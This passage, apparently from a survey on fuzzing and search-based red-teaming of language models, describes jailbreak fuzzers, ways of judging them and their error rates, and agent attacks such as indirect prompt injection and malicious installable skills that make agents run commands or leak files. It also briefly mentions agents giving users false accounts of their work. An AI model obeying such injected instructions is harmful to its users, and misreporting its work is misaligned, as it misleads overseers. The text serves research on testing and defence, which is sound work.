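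TurboFuzzLLM also replaces the tree search. For each human template, it keeps a table of how well each operator has done on that template and its descendants. After each use, the operator's entry moves about 40% of the way towards the latest mutant's success rate, so an entry of 0.10 rises to about 0.26 if that mutant succeeds on half the questions. The fuzzer picks operators at random, with better chances for those with higher entries, but at least a fifth of the time it picks without using the table. It chooses templates in a similar way.

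The comparison used 200 questions from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Both tools had 4,000 queries, the same mutating model and the same judge.

| Model | GPTFuzzer: questions answered | TurboFuzzLLM: questions answered | GPTFuzzer: queries per success | TurboFuzzLLM: queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
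| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |

GPTFuzzer reached a 69% attack success rate on GPT-4o with five times the query budget. Attack success rates therefore depend heavily on how many queries the tester allows, and they are hard to interpret when that number is not reported.

To find out which changes mattered, Goel and colleagues removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4o again. Success fell from 98% to 31% without the rule for giving up early, to 54% without any of the new operators, and to 75% with operators chosen at random. The largest gain came from not wasting queries, as it did for Böhme and colleagues with AFLFast. Goel and colleagues report one figure for each configuration, so the smaller differences may partly be due to chance.

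An independent comparison supports this reading. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran both tools as baselines for their own fuzzer. On twelve open models, each tool made 100 templates and tested every one on 520 questions, so skipping useless tests could not help. GPTFuzzer's best five templates succeeded on 89% of questions on average, and TurboFuzzLLM's on 84%. With a limit of 100 queries per question against Llama-2-7B-Chat, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 of 50 questions and GPTFuzzer on 15. There is also nothing to skip with a single question, so TurboFuzzLLM's advantage in that test probably comes from the new operators.

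Goel and colleagues then tried the templates found on GPT-4o, with no further search, on 100 questions from another collection. Together the templates succeeded on 97% of the questions, and the best one alone succeeded on 69%.

### Genetic algorithms

*AutoDAN* (2023) describes a genetic algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts by recombining both whole passages and the wording within them. Its fitness function measures the probability the model assigns to a compliant opening to its reply, so two prompts that both fail can still receive different scores. This score is much closer to a branch distance than GPTFuzzer's reward is, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities to compute it.

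A graded score doesn't guarantee progress. The genetic algorithm performed poorly on Llama 2 when the model had a robust system prompt, which is a standing instruction from whoever deploys it. *AutoDAN* compares this to a vanishing gradient, where changes to the input barely affect the score, so the score can't guide the search.

Goel and colleagues reprint results in which AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of the HarmBench questions against Zephyr 7B, an open model. But Zephyr answered 83% of them when testers asked the questions directly. AutoDAN succeeded on 10.5% against R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist a different automated attack. TurboFuzzLLM reached 99.5% on R2D2.

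Other evolutionary tools search for prompts that elicit toxic replies, and a classifier can score each reply for toxicity. Like GPTFuzzer, these tools tend to concentrate on one family of inputs. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that selection on a single score can raise fitness by repeatedly exploiting one lineage. Its method treats groups of prompts as species and takes them into account when choosing parents, so that other lineages survive.

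### Newer models

GPTFuzzer's results have not held up on all later models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GPTFuzzer succeeded in 73% of attempts against Vicuna, 39% against Llama 2 and 34% against GPT-4o, but only 1% against Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models were not always more resistant, since the rate against Llama 3 was 79%.

Some newer models resist known jailbreak prompts much better than they resist attacks that search for a working prompt. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they withstand attacks. Gemini 3 scored 95 against fixed jailbreak prompts and 20 against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its prompt in response to the target's replies. GPT-5 scored 99 and 75, and Claude 4.5 scored nearly 100 and 96. Testing only with fixed prompts would make these models look more alike than they are.

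Feedback that shows only whether an attempt succeeded gives a search little help against a model that rarely fails. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) reports that on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a fuzzer succeeded on 4% of questions with pass-or-fail feedback and on 21% with a continuous score from inside the model.

### How much the mutating model contributes

A capable language model that rewrites a template many times might succeed without any fuzzing strategy. Zalewski could measure what coverage contributed to AFL by switching it off. The GPTFuzzer experiments have no exact equivalent, because even the variant that chooses templates at random draws from a pool to which the fuzzer adds only successes. The closest test is the single-question experiment, in which the feedback has no effect. GPTFuzzer still succeeded on 43 of the 46 questions there, so on Llama 2, rewriting human templates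 up to 500 times was enough by itself for nearly all of them.

Feedback mattered more when one template had to work on many questions. The best template reached 37% with random choice and 60% with tree search, and ChatGPT did the rewriting in both cases. Yu and colleagues also point to Masterkey, which had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template without feedback and did about as well as the human templates. But they gave Masterkey only five rewrites and their own tool hundreds, so the comparison doesn't show whether feedback or more attempts made the difference.

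GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM both used Mistral Large 2 as the mutating model in the comparison on GPT-4o, so the rise from 28% to 98% must come from the operators and the search. However, two of the new operators only attach fixed text, and removing one of them lowered the result by 29 points, so part of the gain comes from knowledge about jailbreaks that Goel and colleagues built into the tool.

*FERRET* (2026), a red-teaming system, directly varies the feedback to an attacking model, which writes conversation openers when given a sample of its earlier attempts. Against Meta's Llama Maverick, the success rate was 33.0% when the sample contained only successes, 21.7% when it was a random mixture and 16.2% when it contained only failures. Information about what has worked evidently helps the attacker, even when the attacking model stays the same.

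The strength of the mutating model matters too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that, for a fixed set of targets, a model's success as an attacker rose linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and attackers lost their advantage once the target was more capable. A fuzzer that keeps the same mutating model should therefore do worse against each new generation of targets, however good its schedule is. This may explain some of GPTFuzzer's decline, along with better safety training.

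How much search improves on a single well-written prompt also depends on the target model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared a tree search with a persuasive prompt that the attacker wrote once, without feedback. Against Claude Fable 5.1, the single prompt succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, within a percentage point of the tree search. It succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Claude Fable 5, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies did far better against both.

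## From crashes to judges and state checks, 2023 to 2026

The single persuasive prompt against Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of 0.42%, or about one success in 240 attempts. With a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, the measured success rate would be higher than that even for a model that never failed. Fuzzers that look for crashes rarely have this difficulty, but testers of text face Weyuker's oracle problem, so they have to build a judge and then measure its error rate.

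### Five judges and 1,540 replies

GPTFuzzer has to judge every reply, so Yu and colleagues compared five ways of judging them. They sent ChatGPT 100 questions inside each of the 77 human-written templates and labelled all 7,700 replies by hand. They trained their own classifier on the replies to 80 of the questions by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model. They tested all five judges on the 1,540 replies to the other 20 questions.

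| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks it flagged | Other replies it flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

The two lowest accuracies are worse than they look, because the rates in the table imply that about 35% of the replies were jailbreaks. A judge that called every reply a refusal would therefore have been right about 65% of the time.

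Phrase matching counts a reply as a jailbreak if it contains no stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot". It missed two thirds of the jailbreaks, perhaps because many replies that comply also include an apology or a warning. The moderation service flags content that breaks OpenAI's usage policies, but a jailbreak may contain no offensive words. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a reply that recommends gathering a skilled team and planning carefully is harmful only if the question was about a crime. A judge therefore has to read the reply together with the question.

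Speed mattered too. At GPT-4's pace, judging 50,000 replies one after another would take about 47 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the classifier.

### Partial compliance

All these accuracies depend on the hand labels, and Yu and colleagues had to define a jailbreak before labelling the replies. They found that earlier papers had labelled many replies without clearly stating their criteria. The difficult cases are replies that partly comply, giving the forbidden content but warning that using it would be illegal. Yu and colleagues counted these as jailbreaks.

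Other researchers define failure differently. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measures how much a reply would help someone who wanted to do harm. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers rated whether the model was willing to comply, and ignored whether the content would work. If a model writes malicious code that doesn't run, the reply is a failure by the second standard, but by the first it gives an attacker almost no help.

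People who share a definition can agree well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 assignments by outside labellers and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. But a judge with 95% accuracy against one set of labels may do much worse against labels that follow another definition.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to how far to trust its alarms, because that depends on how common real failures are. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 replies, of which 100 (1%) are real failures. Yu and colleagues' classifier flags 94.12% of real failures, so it catches about 94. It also flags 2.71% of the 9,900 harmless replies, or about 268. Only 94 of its 362 alarms (26%) are right, and the measured attack success rate is 3.6% instead of 1%. On the original test set, where about 35% of the replies were jailbreaks, about 95% of its alarms were right.

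This calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates carry over to other models and templates, which may not be true. The classifier was trained on ChatGPT's replies to 77 templates, and another model may word its refusals differently. But a model that rarely fails may give mostly flat refusals, which are probably easier to classify.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

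measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. A tester who knows both can solve for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example this gives (3.62% − 2.71%) / (94.12% − 2.71%), or 1%. But when failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If that rate were 3.5%, the same measurement would imply a true failure rate of only about 0.14%. A tester would need many hand-labelled replies to tell these cases apart.

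### How a search amplifies the judge's mistakes

GPTFuzzer's judge also decides which templates to keep, so a template whose reply it wrongly flags joins the pool and earns a reward. Templates mutated from it are likely to draw similar replies that mislead the judge in the same way, so they earn rewards too, and the search drifts towards the judge's mistakes. Coverage can also mislead AFL's search, but AFL reports a failure only when the program crashes.

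Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely even if the fuzzer learns nothing from them. GPTFuzzer allowed up to 500 queries per question and stopped at the first success. If each harmless reply had an independent 2.71% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 50% after 25 queries and 94% after 100. Real errors are not independent, since a judge that recognises one refusal will probably recognise another in similar words. Still, a long search gives a judge many chances to be wrong, and a single false alarm ends the search and counts as a success.

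### StrongREJECT and HarmBench

In 2024 two groups tried to replace the improvised judges of the first jailbreak papers. Souly and colleagues began with a published claim that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they repeated the experiment, the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model that decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1,

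score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2.

For example, a reply that does not refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or 0.375. A refusal scores 0, as does rambling that is neither specific nor convincing.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. The table shows results for five of the nine judges they compared. The middle column is the average difference from the human score on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' rankings of the jailbreak methods, where 1 is a perfect match.

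| Judge | Average overstatement | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier scoring prompt | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with scoring instructions | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The negative correlation for phrase matching means that it tended to rank the less harmful methods higher. Souly and colleagues explain that jailbreaks often make the model less capable as they get past its safety training, so it stops refusing but has little useful to say. Phrase matching missed most jailbreaks in Yu and colleagues' test but greatly overstated them here, so a judge's errors on one collection of replies are a poor guide to its errors on another.

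The HarmBench classifier came from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), whose *HarmBench* combines 510 harmful behaviours with a standard testing procedure. They found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work. When success was judged by phrase matching, changing the maximum length of the model's reply shifted the success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the limit at 512 tokens (words or word fragments).

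Mazeika and colleagues also tested classifiers on replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and replies to a different harmful request. Many earlier classifiers failed these tests. They also recommended judging the final results with a classifier that the attack had not used during its search, because several earlier papers had scored attacks with the same measure the attacks were designed to increase. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, HarmBench does not require a judgment about harm, because a program compares hashes (short codes computed from passages) of the reply and the original.

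### Judges on the output of a search

*A Coin Flip for Safety* later tested judges on the kind of reply that attacks produce. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The simplest attack sent the request unchanged, while Best-of-N tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions and picked the reply that a judge scored as most harmful. A smaller, fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged.

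By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these flagged replies, or 22%, harmful. The paper prints 78% next to that number, which leaves some doubt about the correct figure. However, it also reports that the number of replies fell as the harm rating rose, which fits 22%.

The researchers then ran four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests to Llama 3.1, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time, and on a larger Gemma model up to 58%. Changing the alarm threshold did not fix this, and neither did averaging several judges, because the judges sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

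These judges would look far better than a coin flip on an ordinary mix of replies, because this sample contained only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. But success rates depend on the flagged replies, and the judges were of little help in separating real successes from false ones among them.

The study also supports the idea that searches exploit judges. People's ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had not flagged, so missed jailbreaks were not counted.

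The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also found that the judges' average accuracy rose to 70% when only the 41 requests they judged best were kept. A test limited to those requests is more reliable, but it leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It replaces the single open-ended question about a reply with several simpler tasks, which misses more jailbreaks but raises fewer false alarms. Its experiments used only small models, and the paper warns that an attack optimized against the method's verdicts could learn to fool it too.

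### Comparing success rates from different papers

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it makes sense to compare two attack success rates only if both measure the same kind of success and the judge and test questions measure it accurately.

One paper reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a separate classifier picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two rates measure success over different numbers of tries, so the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better.

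Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone could go by sending 160 plain requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model and drawing 50 replies to each, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but it suggests that much of the apparent strength of a jailbreak may come from repetition. Judges also add randomness, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies this together with the randomness in the model's replies.

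Some of the 160 test requests were also harmless. For example, a model can give tips for using adult dating apps without breaking any reasonable rule. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered.

Even with identical questions and equal numbers of tries, a judge can make two equally safe models look different. In one paper's example, both models give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. It flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second. The measured attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. The paper recommends reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

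These objections matter less when the tester only wants to find weaknesses. As Chouldechova and colleagues note, red-teaming often serves to prove that a failure exists, and a person can confirm a single reply by reading it. A fuzzer's 362 alarms, of which 94 are real, would then still be useful, though the same numbers would be misleading in a ranking of models.

### Checking the judge before the search

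Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) checked their judge before relying on it in *STELLAR*, a search-based testing tool from researchers at BMW and in Munich. They used the tool to test general chatbots and in-car assistants that recommend places to go. On 1,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs about safety, GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 score of 0.79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures found. Because F1 depends on how common failures are, Yu and colleagues' classifier, which scores about 0.95 on its own test set, would score about 0.41 if only 1% of replies were failures.

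For the in-car assistant, ten people at BMW rated 30 exchanges, and the judge's F1 score was 0.71. The raters agreed fairly well on whether a reply was relevant and whether it offered a next step. Their agreement on whether it was direct was lower, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, so there was no single human verdict on directness for the judge to match.

STELLAR uses graded scores from the judge during the search and yes-or-no safety verdicts only afterwards. Like a conventional fuzzer, it separates feedback from the oracle, but GPT-4o-mini supplies both the scores and the verdicts and may make the same mistake in both. The two tasks also require different strengths. DeepSeek-V3 had the best F1 score for safety verdicts, 0.80, but only 0.40 for graded scores.

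Part of the in-car test doesn't require judging text. The assistant returns a structured list of places, with details such as cuisine and rating, and a program compares those details with the request. If the user asks for a rating of at least 4 and the assistant offers a restaurant rated 3.5, the program can detect the mismatch.

### AgentVigil

A program can make the same kind of check on an agent, a system in which a language model uses tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. A failing agent may change a file, send a message or call a tool it was not supposed to use. A tester can check the resulting state directly instead of judging what the agent wrote.

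Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, built a fuzzer around such checks. It tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a product review, to make it carry out the attacker's task. In one example, an injected email makes an agent send sensitive information to someone, and the tester checks that person's inbox. The main experiments used existing benchmarks whose software inspects the environment after each run.

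AgentVigil has the same five mutation operators as GPTFuzzer and a similar tree search. Its oracle is clearer than GPTFuzzer's but still gives only a yes or no for each task. To get more guidance, AgentVigil tries each new prompt on many tasks and scores it by the share that succeed, plus a bonus, absent from GPTFuzzer, for tasks on which no earlier prompt had succeeded. A prompt that succeeds on four tasks, three of them new, can therefore outscore one that succeeds on six tasks that earlier prompts had already solved. The paper calls this coverage, meaning coverage of tasks rather than code.

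On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for personal assistants, handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini. The fuzzer's starting prompts, which the researchers had collected from several sources, reached 63%, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised the rate to 71%. Most of the gain therefore came from better starting prompts. On tasks that the fuzzer had not searched, its five best prompts reached 65%, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same five prompts succeeded on only 4% of those tasks, half the rate of the handwritten attacks.

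### A fuzzer for agents with installable skills

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes TrustProbe, which tests what a malicious skill could make an agent do. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that a user installs to teach an agent a task, and anyone can publish one.

The language model inside an agent has no useful branches to count, but the software around it is ordinary code that loads skills, passes text to the model and runs the tools the model calls. TrustProbe first finds the places where this software performs a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. It then traces paths backwards from each one through the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It found 1,566 such paths in 11 open-source agents.

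For each path, a language model writes a plausible skill file, and TrustProbe puts a unique marker string, called a canary, into one of its fields. It installs the skill, runs the agent in a fresh session and records which functions ran. If the run doesn't confirm the path, the file goes back into a pool with a score. With the default settings,

score = σ + 10/(1 + d) − π.

Here d is the smallest number of calls between any function the run reached and the sensitive operation. A run that stops four calls away scores 2 points for distance, one that stops a single call away scores 5, and one that reaches the operation scores 10. σ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the skill's task fits the target, and π grows each time the fuzzer picks the same file or path. Much like the approach level in evolutionary test generators, the distance gives credit for a near miss. The language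 model's rating is less reliable, but it only guides the search.

The oracle is much stricter. It requires that the sensitive operation run, that the canary appear among the values passed to it, and that the program's stack match the path TrustProbe predicted. The researchers then check separately for an effect, such as a changed test file or a request that reaches a server they control. Like a sanitizer, this instrumentation exposes an error that would not otherwise disrupt the program.

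TrustProbe reached 73.4% of the paths but confirmed a vulnerability on only 104 of them (6.6%). All 104 produced the harmful effect. In 49 cases the skill could make the agent run a command, and in another 49 it could disclose or alter files. As in ordinary fuzzing, reaching the dangerous code was much easier than triggering a failure there. Each path is counted separately, so a single missing check that lies on several paths may be counted more than once.

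The first skill files exposed 75 of the 104 vulnerabilities, and mutation added the other 29. When the fuzzer chose files at random instead of by score, mutation found only about nine. Replacing the tailored first files with a generic template cut the total to 46. These are small numbers from single configurations, but they suggest that both the seeds and the feedback mattered. When the researchers pasted the same skill text into the chat as an ordinary message, only 33 of the vulnerabilities reappeared, so a fuzzer that tested only the chat window would have missed most of them.

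A state check can show that the command ran, but it can't determine whether the agent should have run it. Users install skills for the agent to follow, so one might object that the agent did as it was told. The researchers count a case as a failure if the skill's text reached a sensitive operation without validation, without the user's consent to that kind of use, and without a record of where the text came from. The main experiments also used permissive settings that did not ask for approval. The most convincing cases come from a second experiment, which used the strictest settings that could run unattended. In that experiment, 31 of the 89 vulnerabilities in agents with configurable approval still worked. All the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and another model might refuse more or fewer of these tasks.

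The vulnerable paths are also in ordinary use. In 25.1% of 2,963 test runs with 633 published skills, text from the skill passed along one of them. That doesn't make those skills malicious, but the researchers turned 15 of them into working attacks with small edits.

### Failures that leave no trace

State checks find only the changes that testers thought to look for. If a check inspects only one inbox, an agent that deletes a calendar entry passes. TrustProbe's canary has a similar gap, because an agent that rewords the skill's text before using it may drop the exact marker.

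Other failures leave nothing in the environment to inspect. An agent may complete the task correctly and then give the user a false account of how it did so. Bad medical advice causes harm after the test, when someone follows it, and an insult or instructions for a crime are harmful as text. Deception can also mislead the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which models answered harmful requests with deceptive replies that only sounded harmful, and safety classifiers counted them as harmful. To recognise such a reply, a judge has to know the subject well enough to notice that the answer is wrong.

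## Grids of risks and styles in place of code coverage, 2024 to 2026

A judge or a state check can show that a test exposed a failure, but testers also need to know what their tests have left out. Code coverage partly measures this for ordinary programs. For language models, testers instead classify prompts in a grid, by the kind of harm requested and the style of the request, and record which cells their tests have reached. Testers call the grid an archive when a search keeps the best input found for each cell.

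### The best prompt in each cell

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced this kind of archive in 2015 with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm. An ordinary evolutionary search looks for a single best design, so engineers who want a fast robot may get only tall, light ones. MAP-Elites lets them divide designs by height and weight, and it keeps the fastest robot it finds for each combination. A slow, heavy robot therefore survives until the search finds a faster one of similar height and weight. The algorithm also creates new designs by changing the survivors, and a change to a heavy robot sometimes produces a light one that is faster than the best light robot so far.

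AFL similarly picks the fastest, smallest input for each edge. But the program determines which edges exist, whereas the user of MAP-Elites chooses the categories.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming. Their grid crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles, which gave 100 cells. Suppose the cell for fraud and slang holds a prompt that drew only a vague hint from the model under test. The search picks another prompt from the grid, say one about violence written as role play. A language model rewrites it to be about fraud, then rewrites it again in slang. If the result is nearly the same as the prompt it came from, the search drops it. Otherwise the model under test answers it, and a judge compares the new reply with the vague hint. The new prompt replaces the old one only if the judge finds the new reply more harmful, and the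 other 99 cells stay the same either way.

Because the judge compares two replies, a prompt that gets a partial answer can replace one that gets a flat refusal, whereas GPTFuzzer would have discarded both. If the judge overrates how harmful a reply is, the prompt that produced it keeps its cell until another reply seems even more harmful.

Samvelyan and colleagues reported that Rainbow Teaming had attack success rates above 90% on every model they tested, including versions of Llama 2. Those models are now old. The figure also isn't comparable with GPTFuzzer's, because GPTFuzzer had to get answers to a fixed list of questions, while Rainbow Teaming could use any request in a category that the model would answer.

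Ferret, a successor from the same year and unrelated to the 2026 FERRET system, generates several rewrites at each step and ranks them before choosing one. Attacks on agents now use the same kind of archive. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) test defences against strong attacks, including a genetic search that evolves a MAP-Elites grid of prompt injections over 31 generations of eight candidates for each task.

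### Eight features with five values

A grid with two axes is small enough to fill, but describing prompts in more detail soon produces too many cells. ASTRAL, a tool for testing the safety of language models, describes each prompt by features such as its safety category and its style of persuasion, and uses a coverage matrix to work through the combinations. Sorokin and colleagues, who built STELLAR, give an example of eight features with five possible values each, which makes 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. At five seconds per test, trying each one once would take more than 22 days.

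Software testers have long had the option of combinatorial testing, which requires a suite to cover every combination of values for any few features, rather than for all the features together. The assumption is that most failures depend on only a few features. Eight features with five values each form 28 pairs of features, and each pair has 5 × 5 combinations of values, so there are 700 pairs of values to cover. Each prompt has a value for every feature, so it covers 28 of the 700. A suite needs at least 700/28, or 25, prompts and in practice a few more, which would run in two or three minutes.

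Covering every combination of values for any four features takes more prompts. There are 70 groups of four features with 625 combinations each, or 43,750 in all. Each prompt covers 70 of them, so the suite needs at least 625 prompts, which take about 52 minutes to run. It may still miss a failure that needs five particular values together.

### Evolving the features

STELLAR searches combinations of prompt features instead of trying to cover them all. It describes a prompt by its content (such as the kind of harm or the cuisine of a restaurant), style (such as slang or politeness) and perturbations (such as missing words or filler like "hm"). The search changes these features, and a language model writes a new sentence from each set of features and a few examples.

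Crossover swaps features between two parent requests. If one is for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and the other is for a German bar rated 5, swapping the cuisines gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation changes individual features, for example turning the Italian restaurant rated 4 into a French bakery rated 4. In the safety tests, each of the eight features had a 12% chance of changing, so a mutation altered about one feature on average. Rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.

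This design lets a program record exactly which combinations the search has tried, which is hard when a model rewrites whole templates. But the record is accurate only if the sentences match their features. Two domain experts reviewed 50 requests generated for the navigation tests and on average judged 93.5% of them valid.

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random sampling of features, with combinatorial testing of four features at a time and, in the safety tests, with ASTRAL. STELLAR exposed 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. On safety, the share of STELLAR's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B. ASTRAL beat both random sampling and combinatorial testing on only two of the six models, so its coverage matrix helped little in finding failures.

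The argument that there are too many combinations to test them all fits the navigation tests better than the safety tests. The navigation features allow 11,664,000 combinations, and testing each once would take almost two years at five seconds per test. For the safety tests, the settings that Sorokin and colleagues list allow only 5,600, which would take less than eight hours. Because every safety combination could have been tried once, STELLAR's advantage there comes from concentrating on those that fail often.

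### More failures or more kinds of failure

A search that concentrates on failures tends to find the same ones repeatedly. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in STELLAR and introduce STELLAR-D to counter it. STELLAR-D keeps an archive of failing prompts and rewards a new prompt both for drawing a bad reply and for being far from every prompt in the archive. It also regularly replaces the weakest prompts in the population with random new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random prompts for each replacement and uses the one furthest from the archive.

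To measure variety, they pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and calculated the share of clusters each sample covered. The table gives averages over six models for the safety tests and over three for tests of an open-source navigation assistant.

| Method | Safety: failures per run | Safety: clusters reached | Navigation: failures per run | Navigation: clusters reached |
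|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% | 136 | 75% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% | 89 | 84% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% | 91 | 86% |
| Combinations of four features | 83 | 61% | 48 | 85% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% | – | – |
| Random sampling | 77 | 65% | 50 | 82% |

The diversified searches found fewer failures than STELLAR but more kinds of failure. The article reports that the difference in failures on the safety tests was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with its own counts, in which both diversified searches found fewer failures on all six models. On GPT-4o they averaged 96 and 114 failures, against 216 for STELLAR.

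Random sampling did at least as well on variety. It reached the most clusters on the safety tests and averaged 78% over all five systems in the study, the same as STELLAR-DS. However, the comparison used equal-sized samples of failures. In GPT-OSS-120B, random sampling found about 21 failures per run and STELLAR found 155, so the comparison used only about 20 from each. It therefore measures how varied a small sample is, and STELLAR's full set could contain as many kinds of failure as the random one, or more.

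A third set of tests, on an assistant that controls windows, lights and heating, shows that covering the inputs evenly doesn't guarantee a wide range of failures. On the open-source version, suites that covered combinations of four features found more than twice as many failures as random sampling, but they reached 28% of the clusters, while random sampling reached 54%.

### Which failures are duplicates?

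Fuzzers group crashes by their stack traces, and the nearest equivalent for text is a measure of similarity. STELLAR uses a neural network to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If two embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way, STELLAR removes one of the prompts. It does this before running the prompt, so it compares inputs, whereas a stack trace records what the program did with an input.

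Jailbreak-Zero (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a red-teaming method from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, removes duplicates among successful prompts by comparing their bigrams, the pairs of neighbouring units of text. It counts a new success as unique only if its similarity to every earlier success is below one third, a limit the researchers chose by inspecting examples.

Text similarity, like stack hashing, can overcount or undercount distinct failures. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) points out that two prompt injections that work in the same way may share almost no words, because details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison. A tester would then count one weakness several times. Conversely, requests for an Italian and a German restaurant may look like duplicates although the assistant handles only one of them correctly.

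Klees and colleagues could check stack hashes against developers' fixes for individual bugs. Language models have no such history of separate fixes, so testers can't check a similarity threshold in the same way, and the number of unique failures they count depends on a threshold that someone chose by eye.

### Counting the cells that broke

Jailbreak-Zero also has a coverage measure. Its grid crosses safety policies with languages, and in the main setting it has 14 policies and eight languages, or 112 cells. For each cell the attacking model writes 10,000 prompts. If x(p, l) is the number of unique successes for policy p in language l, then

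coverage = (number of cells in which x(p, l) > 1,000) / 112.

If 84 cells pass the limit, coverage is 75%. As with neuron coverage, the result depends on where the tester sets the limit.

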